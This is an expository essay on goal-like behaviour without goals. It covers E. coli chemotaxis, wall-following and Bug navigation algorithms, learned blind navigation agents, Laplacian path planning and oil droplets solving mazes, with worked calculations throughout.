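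Salek, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial chemotaxis in a microfluidic T-maze reveals strong phenotypic heterogeneity*, supply numbers for a worked case. At fairly high concentrations *E. coli* responds to the relative change in concentration, so that going from 100 to 110 µM has the same effect as going from 200 to 220. The sensitivity is then χ = χ_L/c, where χ_L is a constant, and the formula becomes

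b = b₀ (c/c₀)^(χ_L/D)

They took D to be 330 µm² per second and estimated χ_L at 1,400 µm² per second, which makes the exponent about 4.2. (A speed of 20 µm per second and one-second runs would give a D of about 130. Theirs is larger because cells differ in speed and in how far each tumble turns them.) In a closed channel one millimetre long, where the concentration rises evenly from 100 to 200 µM, the cells are 2^4.2, or about 19, times as dense at the rich end as at the poor end, and about 80 per cent of them are in the richer half. Every five minutes, any effect of the starting positions shrinks to 37 per cent or less of its size.

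Air in a tall closed column also settles into an exponential distribution, densest at the bottom, wherever the molecules were released. Gravity causes the drift, and nobody would say that the molecules are trying to reach the floor. Bacteria need a receptor, a memory and a motor to produce their drift, but we can't tell that from the final distribution.

The end state here is also a property of the population, since no single cell arrives and stays. At any moment one cell in five is in the poorer half, and over a day a single cell would visit every part of the channel many times.

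The derivation assumes a gentle gradient that the cells do not change, a fixed number of cells, and the same χ and D for every cell. It also describes the final pattern, which can take a very long time to form. Suppose the attractant has peaks of 100 µM and 150 µM, with a valley of 10 µM between them. In the final pattern, the density at the higher peak is more than five times that at the lower one. But the density in the valley is about one seventeen-thousandth of that at the lower peak, so hardly any cells are crossing at a given time, and cells that began near the lower peak will stay there for much longer than most experiments last. Robots can get stuck in the same way. *Effective Exploration Behavior for Chemical-Sensing Robots* describes a simple chemotaxis algorithm in which a robot goes forward when the concentration is rising and turns at random when it is falling. The robot tends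 to hover around the first local maximum it finds.

### What the cells follow

Salek and colleagues made their gradients for *E. coli* with methylaspartate (MeAsp), a close chemical relative of aspartate that binds to the same receptors but that the cells cannot metabolise. The cells climbed the gradient anyway. MeAsp is convenient for experiments because the bacteria do not consume the gradient as they climb it.

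Experiments also show that the rule responds to the concentration of particular chemicals, not to their value as food. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants unable to metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and that some substances the cells readily metabolised did not attract them. In more recent experiments, biologists set a strong gradient of aspartate or methylaspartate against an opposing gradient of diluted growth medium. The cells first collected near the attractant, and a band of them broke away towards the medium only after they had crowded together past a critical density.

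Separating aspartate from food shows that *E. coli* cells follow a change in receptor activity, although an observer who saw them only in the gut, where the two usually occur together, might well say that they pursue food. This rules out food as the end state the cells pursue, but it does not settle whether they have a goal, because a falcon that dives at a decoy is also following a signal that has been separated from the prey. The falcon might also learn to ignore the decoy, whereas nothing in the loop from receptor to motor checks whether the cell has fed.

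*From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, a review of animal and microbial movement, distinguishes navigation from orientation. An ant returning to its nest navigates, because it is trying to reach one particular place. A bacterium only orients, since "any better place will do", though acidity is a partial exception because *E. coli* gathers at an intermediate pH. On this account, the cells end up at the source of the attractant because moving away from it in any direction leads to worse conditions.

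### How much information the climb needs

Recent measurements show that the cells need little information to do this. Attractant molecules reach the receptors at random, so even a perfect counter would make mistakes. Mattingly and colleagues estimate that, at 1 µM, about 120,000 aspartate molecules reach a receptor cluster each second. Chance alone makes that count vary by around 350, or 0.3 per cent. A one-second run straight up a gradient about a centimetre long changes the concentration by only 0.2 per cent. Following a 1977 paper by Howard Berg and Edward Purcell, physicists had long believed that this noise was what limited bacterial sensing.

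Mattingly and colleagues compared the information about the current rate of change available to a perfect counter of arriving molecules with the information in the kinase activity of real cells. In shallow gradients the cells had about 1 per cent of the perfect counter's information, and at most 1.4 per cent. In the steepest gradient considered, they had about 10 per cent, mainly because a perfect counter gains little more once the signal is strong. The best 5 per cent of cells were probably only about five times closer to the perfect counter's limit than the typical cell. Most of the loss came from slow random fluctuations in the kinase, which were much larger than the noise from arriving molecules. The group had earlier found that a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits per second in a centimetre-long gradient. One bit answers one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so the cell gets one such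 answer about every hundred seconds, during which it makes dozens of runs.

Endres reports that, in simulations, an ideal cell that used all the information in the arriving molecules drifted a few times faster than a real one. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, listed reasons why evolution might not have produced more precise sensing. The receptors have to work over a wide range of concentrations and detect several different substances, a more precise sensor might use too much energy, and the gradients that groups of migrating cells produce may be steep enough that a poor sensor works.

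Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, offers an explanation of why such a poor sensor works. He compares *E. coli* with the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose much larger cells measure the gradient across their own bodies and move in the direction they estimate. A wrong estimate sends the cell the wrong way, so its performance falls as the noise rises. *E. coli* never estimates a direction. Noise makes some of its runs too long and others too short, but equally for runs up and down the gradient, so the errors cancel in the average drift. His calculation holds for shallow gradients and noise that is independent from one moment to the next, and he says stronger gradients or correlated noise may change the result. The kinase fluctuations that Mattingly and colleagues measured last about nine seconds, longer than a typical run, so the second condition is a real restriction.

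Cells with a poorer sensor climb the gradient more slowly and gather less tightly, but they still gather in the same place. Passing the equifinality test, by reaching one end state from many starts, is therefore very weak evidence of how much information a system has about its surroundings.

### Pillars in the way

The cases so far had no obstacles between the cells and the source. Rashid, Long and colleagues, in *Adjustment in tumbling rates improves bacterial chemotaxis on obstacle-laden terrains* (2019), put *E. coli* in chambers one millimetre square and a hundredth of a millimetre high, with evenly spaced pillars covering 0, 16, 25, 36, 49 or 64 per cent of the floor. Fresh medium or aspartate entered at one corner. They counted the cells remaining in the chamber over time.

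In the experiment, cells left at nearly identical rates regardless of how much area the pillars covered. Four models of chemotaxis, including Keller and Segel's, had predicted that more pillars would slow the exits. Round and square pillars gave the same result, as did pillars of different sizes covering the same total area.

Rashid and colleagues then found two changes to one of the models that would reproduce this. Cells had to release a chemical signal to other cells only when their own surroundings were improving, and each cell had to tumble less often the more times it had hit an obstacle. To test the second change, they filmed single cells and counted a tumble whenever a cell's path turned more than 80 degrees. Cells tumbled about 30 per cent less often at 64 per cent coverage than in an empty chamber. Within the crowded chamber, they also tumbled about 10 per cent less often in the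 second half of their tracks than in the first.

The group interpreted this as a short-term memory of how cluttered the surroundings are, but the evidence is suggestive and incomplete. A cell that meets a wall tends to swim along it, which by itself reduces the turning that the cameras could see, and Rashid and colleagues did not separate tumbles caused by the cell's motors from turns caused by the walls. They relied on the further 10 per cent fall, since the walls had not changed between the first and second half. But the cells had moved in the meantime and may have met the walls differently. Nobody has yet identified the molecular mechanism.

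Physics alone can alter how bacteria travel among obstacles. *Enhanced propagation of motile bacteria on surfaces due to forward scattering* describes cells swimming close to a surface with tiny obstacles on it. At an obstacle density of 2 per cent, the cells spread about 12 per cent faster than on a smooth surface, because collisions knocked them out of their usual curved paths. At 6 per cent they no longer spread faster, and at higher densities the obstacles slowed them down. So this kind of scattering does not obviously explain a constant exit rate at 64 per cent coverage, though the two set-ups are very different.

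The constant exit rate also depended on communication between cells. *E. coli* in a gradient releases its own attractant, which strengthens the signal for cells further from the source. When the experimenters used cells without intact communication, the exit rate was no longer constant. The result therefore applies to a population, and a single cell might do worse at getting past the pillars.

If the tumbling rate does fall with each collision, it is less clear that the cell still follows a fixed feedback rule. In the revised model, the time between tumbles grows with the number of obstacles the cell has met. That law stays the same throughout the test, and the collision count is a stored quantity, like the methylation level or the integral controller's running total. But any kind of learning can be described as an unchanging law that updates a memory, so the definition also requires the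 memory to be short. Methylation easily meets this requirement, with a memory of about seven seconds, but a collision count that lasts for the whole trial does not. It makes sense to call the cell in the revised model a fixed rule with one slowly adjusting setting, because the count affects only how often the cell turns, not which signal it follows. Evolution can make a similar adjustment while each cell's rule stays fixed. When biologists let *E. coli* evolve in surroundings full of traps, the populations came to have the average run time that gave the fastest progress for that density of traps.

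### Junctions and dead ends

A swimmer that turns at random every second can get around a pillar easily, but a maze is harder. Salek and colleagues built a maze with four T-shaped junctions in a row, and at each one a cell could go up or down a gradient. They first tested a mix of normal cells and mutants without working CheA from a marine bacterium, *Marinobacter adhaerens*. About seven in ten of the normal cells at a junction were in the richer arm, while the mutants divided evenly. If seven in ten cells go the right way each time, about a quarter will get all four junctions right, compared with one in sixteen by chance.

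With *E. coli* the experimenters used a clone, so all the cells had the same genes. They fitted their model to the first junction and used it to predict the other three. For the weaker of their two gradients, the model predicted that the cells' preference for the rich end of each junction, measured as the steepness of the density profile, would drop more than twentyfold from the first to the fourth, but it rose more than fivefold. The best explanation was that the cells differed in how strongly they responded to the gradient, and the maze sorted them because strong responders were more likely to get through. In a short companion piece, *Bacterial maze runners reveal hidden diversity in chemotactic performance*, Salek, Carrara and colleagues (2019) add that cells that rarely tumble reach the later junctions first, while the sorting of cells that amplify the signal more strongly is more stable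 over time. The exponent of 4.2 in the worked case is therefore an average over individuals, and a single cell's could be much higher or lower. The experiments also ended before the cells reached a steady state, so the pattern at zero flux remains a prediction from the fitted values.

The correct path through this maze always led up the gradient, so the maze tested only how reliably cells follow a signal.

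A dead end can be such a place. Suppose that a fine mesh closes the far end of a narrow channel, and that the attractant comes from a source just beyond it. The attractant passes through the mesh and the cells do not, much like the smell of the food that Köhler dropped outside the dog's wire fence. A robot that always reduced its distance to the goal would stop at the mesh for good. A bacterium keeps tumbling, and so it will eventually come out. If it drifts towards the mesh at speed v and the channel has length L, the average time it takes to get from the mesh to the open end is

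t = (D/v²)(e^(vL/D) − 1 − vL/D)

With D at 330 µm² per second and a drift of 1 µm per second, a cell escapes from a channel one millimetre long in about an hour and a half. A mutant that ignores the attractant and swims at random takes only 25 minutes. When the channel is two millimetres long, the mutant takes an hour and forty minutes and the normal cell takes nearly 39 hours. The normal cell's escape time grows exponentially with the depth of the trap, because every run up the gradient carries it back in. Random tumbling solves the detour in principle, but the feedback rule that helps the cell climb gradients slows its escape.

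In *E. coli in Mazes*, a 2019 conference abstract, Phan, Austin and colleagues wrote that a gradient can easily guide bacteria to food. They similarly expected chemotaxis to fail in a large and complex enough maze, with the cells collapsing at dead ends. They gave this as a reason for building their mazes but offered no measurements for it. A page by the Austin Group, the Princeton laboratory behind the work, shows two of the mazes, one with many loops and the other a branching, lung-like fractal in which each passage leads to smaller ones.

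The laboratory's results, published in 2020, showed that *E. coli* explored the mazes much faster than a random walk without memory would have done, and escaped from the fractal. This was partly because some individual cells made unusually long excursions. The cells also travelled in dense waves, following gradients they made themselves by using up what was around them. At a junction, a wave tended to favour some branches over others. In the fractal, colliding waves scattered into neighbouring passages and carried cells out of places where single swimmers would have stayed. The experimenters cautioned that they did not yet understand many aspects of this, partly because good controls were hard to find, since a different strain of bacteria, the obvious comparison, may have unexpected behaviour of its own.

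## Wall-following robots: how contact rules get around obstacles

A bacterium escapes a dead end by chance, which takes longer in deeper dead ends. A robot with a touch sensor can get out every time by moving forward with one side against the wall. It needs neither a map nor a goal.

### The right-hand rule

On a floor of square tiles with walls along some edges, a robot following the right-hand rule checks the sides of each tile in the order right, ahead, left, behind, and moves through the first open one.

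Suppose a building is three tiles wide and three deep. A pillar fills the middle tile, leaving a corridor of eight tiles around it, each named by its compass direction from the pillar. A partition runs from the pillar to the outer wall between the north and north-east tiles. The only door is in the east wall of the north-east tile.

A robot that starts on the north tile facing west has the outer wall on its right. It goes anticlockwise round the corridor and leaves by the door on its eighth move. A robot on the south tile facing west has the pillar on its right, so it goes clockwise until it meets the partition. It then turns round, comes back with the outer wall on its right and leaves on its twelfth move. The shortest way out takes four moves. A robot on the east tile facing south starts two moves from the door but takes 14 to leave, because it also goes to the partition and back.

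Removing the partition turns the pillar into an island, a piece of wall that touches no other wall. The robot from the north tile still leaves on its eighth move, but the other two now circle the pillar forever. On every lap they cross the north-east tile with the open door straight ahead, but they turn right because the rule checks that side first.

The proof of when the rule works first assumes that the door is shut. The robot always leaves a tile by the first open side anticlockwise from the side where it came in. So, given the side where it left, it must have come in by the first open side clockwise from there. Each move therefore has only one possible predecessor. There are finitely many possible moves (14 with the partition in place, from seven passages with two directions each), so the robot must eventually repeat one. The first move it repeats must be the first one it made, since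 any other would have two different predecessors. Its path is therefore a closed loop.

The robot's right side slides along a wall throughout this loop, so the loop covers the whole face of one connected wall. If the door is in that face, the robot reaches it and leaves once someone opens it. If the door is in another wall, the robot never reaches it. With the partition in place, there is one loop of 14 moves, and the robot gets out from every start. Without the partition, the 16 possible moves form two separate loops of eight, one along the outer wall and one around the pillar.

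The robot also has to start beside a wall. On an open floor its right side is always free, so it turns right at every step and circles the same four tiles. *Evolving Indoor Navigational Strategies Using Gated Recurrent Units In NEAT* (2019) rejects wall-following for indoor navigation because real interiors often have loops and disconnected walls.

### Pledge's count of turns

A 12-year-old found a solution to the island problem. In *Uses of Technology to Enhance Education*, a funding proposal from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Papert (1973) describes children programming a "turtle", a small floor robot with touch sensors. Many first tried to get it around a box by making it go straight while its left side touched the box and turn 90 degrees left when it lost contact. This failed because a real turtle never moves exactly parallel to a wall, so it either drifted away before the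 corner or ran into the box and spun its wheels.

The version that worked was even simpler. If the turtle is touching something on its left, it turns right by 10 degrees; otherwise it turns left by 10 degrees. Then it goes forward a little and repeats. Like an on-off thermostat, it constantly corrects small errors, and it can follow an object of almost any shape.

Jonathan Pledge wanted the turtle to cross a cluttered room and touch the north wall. He planned to send it north until it hit something, have it follow the object, and then send it north again. The difficulty was deciding when it should leave the object. He first had it leave whenever it was facing north, calculating its heading by adding up its turns and ignoring complete rotations. This got it past ordinary objects, but some shapes sent it into an endless loop.

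A hut with a doorway in its west wall is a trap of this kind. The turtle starts inside, goes north, hits the wall and turns right, with the wall on its left. It follows the walls east, south and west, then turns north along the west wall. Because it is facing north again, it stops following the wall, goes straight past the doorway, hits the north wall and begins another lap.

Pledge's solution was to keep track of complete rotations. The turtle adds every right turn to a count, subtracts every left turn, and leaves the wall only when the count is zero. In the hut, the count is 90 as the turtle goes east, 180 going south, 270 going west and 360 when it faces north again. Because the count is not zero, the turtle keeps following the west wall and goes out through the doorway. Outside, it turns left at each corner, and the count falls to 180, then 90, then 0 on the east side of the hut, where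 the turtle leaves the wall and heads north.

The rule always gets the robot out of a maze on a flat surface if there is a way out. On each lap around the outside of an obstacle, the robot turns 360 degrees more to the left than to the right, so the count falls by 360. It must eventually reach zero, and the robot then leaves the wall. The robot can follow a wall forever only on the inside of a closed wall, where the count rises with each lap and there is no way out.

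The robot cannot keep leaving walls and returning to them in an endless loop. Its count is zero every time it leaves a wall, so its turns over the whole loop would have to add up to zero. But LaValle (2020) points out in *Algorithms for maze searching* that the turns in a loop that does not cross itself always add up to one full rotation, clockwise or anticlockwise. The robot's path cannot cross itself because it only goes north when away from the walls, and where two stretches of the path run along the same wall, both join and leave it on the same open side.

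The count is a single number that returns to zero whenever the robot leaves a wall, so Pledge's rule is a fixed feedback rule, like the integral controller with its running total. The guarantee depends on the count being right. *The Pledge Algorithm Reconsidered under Errors in Sensors and Motion* notes that the proof assumes the robot moves and measures its turns exactly. A student team reports on its wiki page, *Embedded Motion Control 2017 Group 3 / Maze Design* (2017), that its turn counter had seemed reliable in testing but missed one turn in the maze challenge, which sent the robot on a needlessly long route.

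Pledge's rule gets a robot out of a maze, but the robot cannot use it to find a particular spot inside one, and in a sealed room the robot circles forever without reporting that there is no exit. Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed in 1978 that a robot can search a whole maze with a little more counting. In LaValle's account, their robot counts how many tiles north of its starting point it is and tracks its turns to tell whether a loop went clockwise or anticlockwise. This lets it always recognise one corner of each obstacle, the westernmost of its southernmost corners. It then behaves as if a thin wall ran south from that corner. These imaginary walls join every obstacle to the outer wall, so the obstacles no longer trap a wall follower, and adding a zigzag to the route takes the robot over every tile.

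If the maze contains an object that the robot can detect on arrival, the robot will find it without a map. A map of a million tiles takes about a million bits of memory, while the count of tiles north takes about 20 bits.

### Bug1 and Bug2

The robots described so far have no information about where any goal is. In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) asked what a robot could be guaranteed to achieve if it knew its own coordinates and the goal's, and had a touch sensor and a few words of memory. They treated the robot as a point on a plane. The obstacles could have any shape, as long as each had a boundary of finite length, no two touched, and any limited area contained only finitely many.

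Their first algorithm, Bug1, works as follows.

1. Go straight towards the goal. Stop on reaching it. On hitting an obstacle, record the place as the hit point.
2. Follow the obstacle's whole boundary back to the hit point, and record which point on it was closest to the goal.
3. Return to that closest point by the shorter way round. If the straight line from there to the goal runs into the obstacle, report that the goal is unreachable and stop. Otherwise, begin again at step 1.

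Bug1 reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable, because it always leaves an obstacle at a point closer to the goal than where it hit that obstacle. It can never return to an obstacle it has left, and only finitely many obstacles are near enough to get in its way. Bug1 also correctly detects when the goal is unreachable. If the line to the goal from the obstacle's closest point leads into the obstacle, a closed wall separates the robot from the goal. If the goal were outside the obstacle, that line would have to lead away from it, since otherwise the line would meet the boundary again at a point even closer to the goal.

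If D is the straight-line distance from start to goal and Σp is the total perimeter of the obstacles that come within D of the goal, Bug1 never travels further than

D + 1.5 Σp

The robot goes around each obstacle once and then at most halfway around again, for a maximum of 1.5 circuits. LaValle notes that the maximum rises to 2 if the robot can't tell which way back is shorter.

Bug2 keeps to the straight line between start and goal.

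1. Go along the line towards the goal. Stop on reaching it. On hitting an obstacle, record the hit point.
2. Follow the boundary, always turning the same way, until it meets the line again at a point closer to the goal than the hit point, with the way ahead clear. Leave the obstacle there and go back to step 1.
3. On returning to the hit point without having found such a place, report that the goal is unreachable and stop.

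Bug2 usually travels less far, since it doesn't go all the way round every obstacle. But if the line crosses a maze-like obstacle many times, the robot may cover some stretches repeatedly. Its limit is

D + Σ(n p/2)

where n is the number of times the line crosses an obstacle and p is that obstacle's perimeter, summed over the obstacles on the line. A convex obstacle has n = 2, so in the worst case the robot goes nearly all the way round it, and on average about half-way. Lumelsky and Stepanov also showed that when the start and the goal are both clear of an obstacle's recesses, Bug2 covers no part of its boundary twice.

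No algorithm with these senses can guarantee a path much shorter than D + Σp. The argument places the robot at the closed end of a corridor that opens away from the goal, and leaves out any stretch of wall that the robot doesn't touch. The robot would behave the same way without those stretches, because it senses walls only by touch. It has to walk out along the wall and then the same distance back towards the goal, and these two distances add up to the length of the two faces of the wall it touched.

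The U-shaped trap from earlier is 2 m deep and 1.5 m wide, with the goal 1 m beyond the closed end. Its thin walls have a perimeter of 11 m, and the robot starts 1 m outside the mouth, so D is 4 m. Bug2 travels 3 m to the closed end, 5.5 m along the wall to the same spot on the other side, and 1 m to the goal, for a total of 9.5 m. Bug1 travels 3 m to the closed end, 11 m around the whole U, 5.5 m back to the point closest to the goal, and 1 m to the goal, for a total of 20.5 m, which is exactly its limit. The shortest possible route is 4.5 m.

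*Multidimensional online robot motion* points out that Bug1's path can be any number of times longer than the shortest route. If a robot using Bug1 hits a thin, kilometre-long wall one metre from the end, it still travels the whole two kilometres around the wall before going on.

### Moving the exit, the goal and the stopping rule

All these robots follow walls and may move similarly through a maze for long stretches, but three changes reveal how they differ. Suppose the Bug robots' goal is a point just outside the door of the small building with the partition.

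| Change | Right-hand rule | Pledge's rule | Bug1 and Bug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door moves to the west wall of the south-west tile | leaves by the new door | leaves by the new door | leave by the new door, then go round to where the old one was |
| The goal moves on an open floor | no effect | no effect | go to the new place if someone enters its coordinates, otherwise to the old one |
| No instruction to stop | goes out and comes back in | keeps going north | stay at the goal |

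When the door moves, the right-hand robot from the north tile gets out in four moves where it previously took eight. This looks like flexible pursuit of the exit, but the robot is simply following the same wall, which now has its gap somewhere else. The Bug robots use the new door only as part of a route to a fixed point, and they finish beside a blank wall. (The stored coordinates are an explicit target in the sense defined earlier.)

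The last row of the table shows whether the end state comes from the rule or from someone stopping the run. Without an instruction to stop, the right-hand robot goes through the door, follows the outside of the building round to the same door and walks back in, so it passes through the exit repeatedly without settling there. Pledge's turtle, on reaching the north wall, would turn right and follow the walls of the room for ever. A Bug robot has persistence with respect to its goal, because its rule sends it towards the goal from any side. It turns back if it overshoots and returns if someone carries it off. The wall followers have persistence only with respect to a wall.

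The Bug robots do need their other stopping rule, the test for an unreachable goal. Without it, a Bug1 robot whose goal is inside a sealed hut would circle the hut, return to the point closest to the goal, drive into the wall and circle the hut again.

The two kinds of robot differ less than they appear to in the table, however. Lumelsky and Stepanov note that a robot can use their algorithms to escape a maze by taking an infinitely distant point as its goal, which leaves it with little more than a preferred direction, like Pledge's north. They also note that Bug1 needs only the distance and direction of the goal, not coordinates.

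*Evolving Indoor Navigational Strategies* describes a later relative, I-Bug, that needs even less. I-Bug uses the strength of a wireless signal from the goal. When it first touches an obstacle, it records the signal strength, then follows the boundary until the signal peaks above the recorded value, where it leaves the obstacle. If someone moves the transmitter, I-Bug goes to the new place without being reprogrammed.

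### Wall-following that agents learned

People designed all the rules described so far. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, instead trained artificial agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses without vision or touch. The agents received the goal's position relative to the start, and their own position and heading. They could go forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. Each agent's policy, which mapped observations to actions, was a small neural network with a memory that persisted between steps. The training rewarded agents for getting closer to the goal and for arriving, and gave no instruction about walls or maps.

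The agents stopped within 20 cm of the goal on 95.1 per cent of journeys in houses they had never been in. They spent most of each journey near a wall, though the training rewarded short paths. They had no collision sensor, but a forward move that covers less distance than usual implies a collision. A simple classifier could detect from the agents' memory, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the last move had hit something.

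The comparison with the Bug family used a version in which an oracle chose left or right at each wall. Path efficiency here is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and a failed journey counts as zero.

| Agent | Journeys that reached the goal | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, blind | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug with an oracle | 100% | 46% |
| Learned, with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

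The fixed rule was more reliable and the learned policy was more efficient. The comparison included only one simple Bug rule, so it does not rule out that another fixed rule could match the learned agents.

Memory separated the learned agents from the earlier wall followers. When the experimenters cut it to a single step, the agents almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels about 89 m. Because the agents used such a long memory, they did not follow a fixed feedback rule in the sense used here, even though the network's weights stayed fixed during the test.

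Wijmans and colleagues then took the memory of an agent that had finished a journey and gave it to a second agent at the same starting point. The second agent cut out the first one's loops and dead ends, rarely followed walls, and reached an efficiency of 85 per cent. It was 13 points more efficient than a second agent that began with an empty memory. This comparison is fairer than one with the first agent, because neither second agent had to attempt the journeys on which the first agent failed. The memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it held usable information about the layout of the house, not just a list of moves to repeat.

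They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its plans overlapped the true ones by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when it used an untrained agent's memory. The difference is clear, but the maps are rough. The transplant is better evidence because it shows that an agent can use the information.

The agents followed walls only when they had not learned the building. When the experimenters trained agents in one house with fixed coordinates, the agents learned nearly perfect shortest paths there and did not follow walls, but they failed every time in any other house. The experimenters did not find convincing evidence that agents with depth cameras stored floor plans in memory. All the experiments were simulated, with no errors in sensing or movement.

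### Why detours do not rank systems

If the test is to get out of the U-shaped trap, the right-hand rule and Pledge's rule, which have no goal, do better than steering straight at the goal. The robot that steers at the goal has its coordinates but stops after 3 m, blocked by the closed end. The right-hand robot senses only what it touches. In the same trap, it meets the closed end, follows one arm of the U back to the mouth, and is out after another 2.75 m. A robot using Pledge's rule gets out the same way, then heads north and passes 0.75 m to one side of the goal.

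The order reverses at a round pillar. The robot that steers at the goal usually gets past it, while the right-hand robot circles it forever. So the result of a detour test depends on how the rule fits the shape of the obstacle. If the robots must also reach the goal and stay there, the wall followers fail at both obstacles, but the robot that steers at the goal also fails at the U.

Köhler used the form of the movement to rule out lucky successes, but that doesn't help here either. The wall follower always leaves the U in one continuous movement that first takes it away from the goal.

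## Detours solved by the surroundings

A wall follower escapes the U-shaped trap because of its rule. A robot that always takes the step that most improves its signal gets stuck at the closed end only because its signal is the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores walls. If the signal is instead the concentration of a substance that spreads from the goal and cannot pass through walls, the same rule takes the robot out of the U and around any other obstacle, as long as it can detect the change in concentration. The robot still senses only what is next to it, and the way the substance spreads determines the route.

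### A concentration with no false peaks

Diffusing molecules move at random, so more of them leave a crowded place than arrive from emptier places nearby. On a flat surface, the concentration c changes over time as

∂c/∂t = D(∂²c/∂x² + ∂²c/∂y²)

where D is the diffusion coefficient. If the source keeps releasing the substance and there is an outlet somewhere, the concentration eventually stops changing. Everywhere except at the source and the outlet, it then satisfies

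∂²c/∂x² + ∂²c/∂y² = 0

This is Laplace's equation, and its solutions are called harmonic functions. They have no peaks except at the source. At any other peak, molecules would flow away in every direction with nothing to replace them, so the concentration there would fall, which can't happen in a steady state. A peak against a wall is impossible for the same reason, because no molecules come out of the wall. If the substance also breaks down as it spreads, a false peak would fall even faster.

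The small building from the wall-following examples has a pillar in the middle, a door in the north-east tile, and a partition between that tile and the north tile. Suppose a source keeps the concentration in the north-east tile at 70 units and a drain keeps it at zero in the north tile. Every other tile settles at the average of its two neighbours, so the concentration falls by 10 units per tile along the long way round from the north-east tile to the north tile. A robot on the north tile that only reduces its distance to the door gets stuck against the partition. A robot that moves towards higher concentration first moves away from the door, then goes round the pillar and reaches the door tile in seven moves. If someone removes the partition and the concentration settles again, the second robot reaches the door tile in one move, with no change to its rule.

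### Planning paths with Laplace's equation

In 1985 the roboticist Oussama Khatib proposed steering robots with imaginary forces. The goal attracts the robot, each obstacle repels it, and the robot follows the combined force. These forces often cancel at places other than the goal, called false minima, where the robot stops.

Connolly, Burns and Weiss (1990), in *Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation*, showed that adding up forces cannot work in general. Their argument uses a maze with a left door and a right door, only one of which is open. In one layout of the inner walls, the robot must set off towards the open door. In another, it must set off in the opposite direction. If forces add up, the inner walls contribute the same force whichever door is open, so opening the left door and closing the right one changes the total force on the robot in the same way in both layouts. But this change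 has to turn the robot from right to left in one layout and from left to right in the other.

Their own method assigns a number to each square of a map, 0 at the goal and 1 on every obstacle. A computer then repeatedly replaces the number in each remaining square with the average of its neighbours until the numbers stop changing. The result is a harmonic function, and the robot moves downhill on it. Subtracting each number from 1 gives the concentration of a substance that the goal releases and the obstacles absorb. The slope can be zero at a saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass, but a short search nearby finds a way down. For one maze on a grid of 55 by 44 squares, the calculation took 639 rounds and 74 seconds on a computer of the time. After that, the computer could find a path from any start in under a second.

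The drawback is that the slope becomes extremely faint. In a long corridor of width w with absorbing walls, the signal falls with distance d as e^(−πd/w), or by a factor of 23 for every corridor width. After about 12 widths, the difference between a square's number and the wall's 1 is too small to store in an ordinary 64-bit number, so the map is flat. Connolly and colleagues ran into such flat areas and proposed doubling all the stored numbers to make small differences visible, dropping any digit that no longer fitted.

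Pritamani, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this remedy in *Frontier Voltage Boost Laplacian Path Planning*, and it created false minima. With four binary digits, for example, neighbouring squares holding 4, 8 and 15 become 8, 0 and 14, which makes the middle square a false minimum. Their method instead solves the area near the goal, freezes it, raises every other value by one and solves again from the edge of the frozen area. On a thousand random maps of a million squares each, it found a path every time, provided the program froze only squares whose values had clearly changed. Without that precaution, up to 7 per cent of attempts failed. They conjecture that the method leaves no false minima, but have not proved it.

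A robot that goes downhill in this way needs no memory or coordinates, but a computer must first have the whole map. According to *Practical Distance Functions for Path-Planning in Planar Domains* (2017), the computer also has to solve the equations again every time the target moves. The Bug robots need neither the map nor the computation, but their paths are longer.

### An oil droplet in a maze

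In a liquid, diffusion does the averaging without a computer, and the object climbing the gradient can be very simple. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) sent drops of oil through a maze. According to a chemistry blog post, *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010), the channels were one millimetre wide and contained an alkaline solution. A gel soaked in hydrochloric acid filled one entrance, and a drop of mineral oil mixed with a weak acid started at the other. Acid spread from the gel into the maze, so the liquid was more acidic closer to the gel. The drop released molecules that affect surface tension, and the difference in acidity between its two sides set up flows in the liquid that pushed it towards the acid.

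The drops took the shortest path to the acid. They pass both the equifinality test and the detour test, though they presumably contain no representation of the exit.

A steep slope usually goes with a short path. If two channels lead from a fork to the source, the concentration rises by the same amount along both, so the slope is steeper along the shorter one. But this can fail when channels branch. Suppose one route is a single channel 10 cm long, while the other runs for 2 cm, splits into four parallel channels of 9 cm each, and rejoins at the source. The second route is 11 cm long, but four channels supply its first stretch, so the slope there is more than twice as steep as along the first route. A drop that followed the steepest slope would take the longer route.

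### Why real gradients run out

Diffusion is slow over long distances. A substance takes roughly L²/D to spread over a distance L, where D is its diffusion coefficient. For a small molecule in water, D is about 400 µm² per second, so spreading takes about 40 minutes over a millimetre and about 80 years over a metre.

Even a settled gradient is only useful over a limited range. Cells such as the amoeba *Dictyostelium* compare the share of their receptors that have attractant bound at the front with the share at the rear. Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing around corners*, put the smallest detectable difference at about 1 per cent. The share of receptors with attractant bound is c/(c + K), where K is the concentration that fills half of them. If the concentration rises in a straight line from zero to c_max over a distance L, a cell of length ℓ experiences a difference of about

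ℓ (c_max/L) K/(c + K)²

A cell 20 µm long in a linear gradient one millimetre long cannot steer at all if the concentration at the source is 0.4K, because the difference in receptor occupancy between its front and rear never exceeds 0.8 per cent. At 8K, it can steer for the first 375 µm, but beyond that too many receptors are full for it to tell front from rear. The best concentration is 2K, but the cell still loses the gradient halfway. No linear gradient can guide such a cell for more than 25 times its length, which is half a millimetre here. This fits the rough limit that Tweedy and colleagues give, and in their experiment, cells in a one-millimetre gradient did worse mainly after the halfway point.

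### Cells that clear the way ahead

*Dictyostelium* can travel much further if it makes the gradient itself. It moves towards cAMP, and an enzyme on its surface breaks cAMP down. When a crowd of cells starts at one end of a channel with the same cAMP concentration everywhere, the cells break down the cAMP around them. This leaves more ahead than behind, so they move forward. The gradient moves with them and stays steep.

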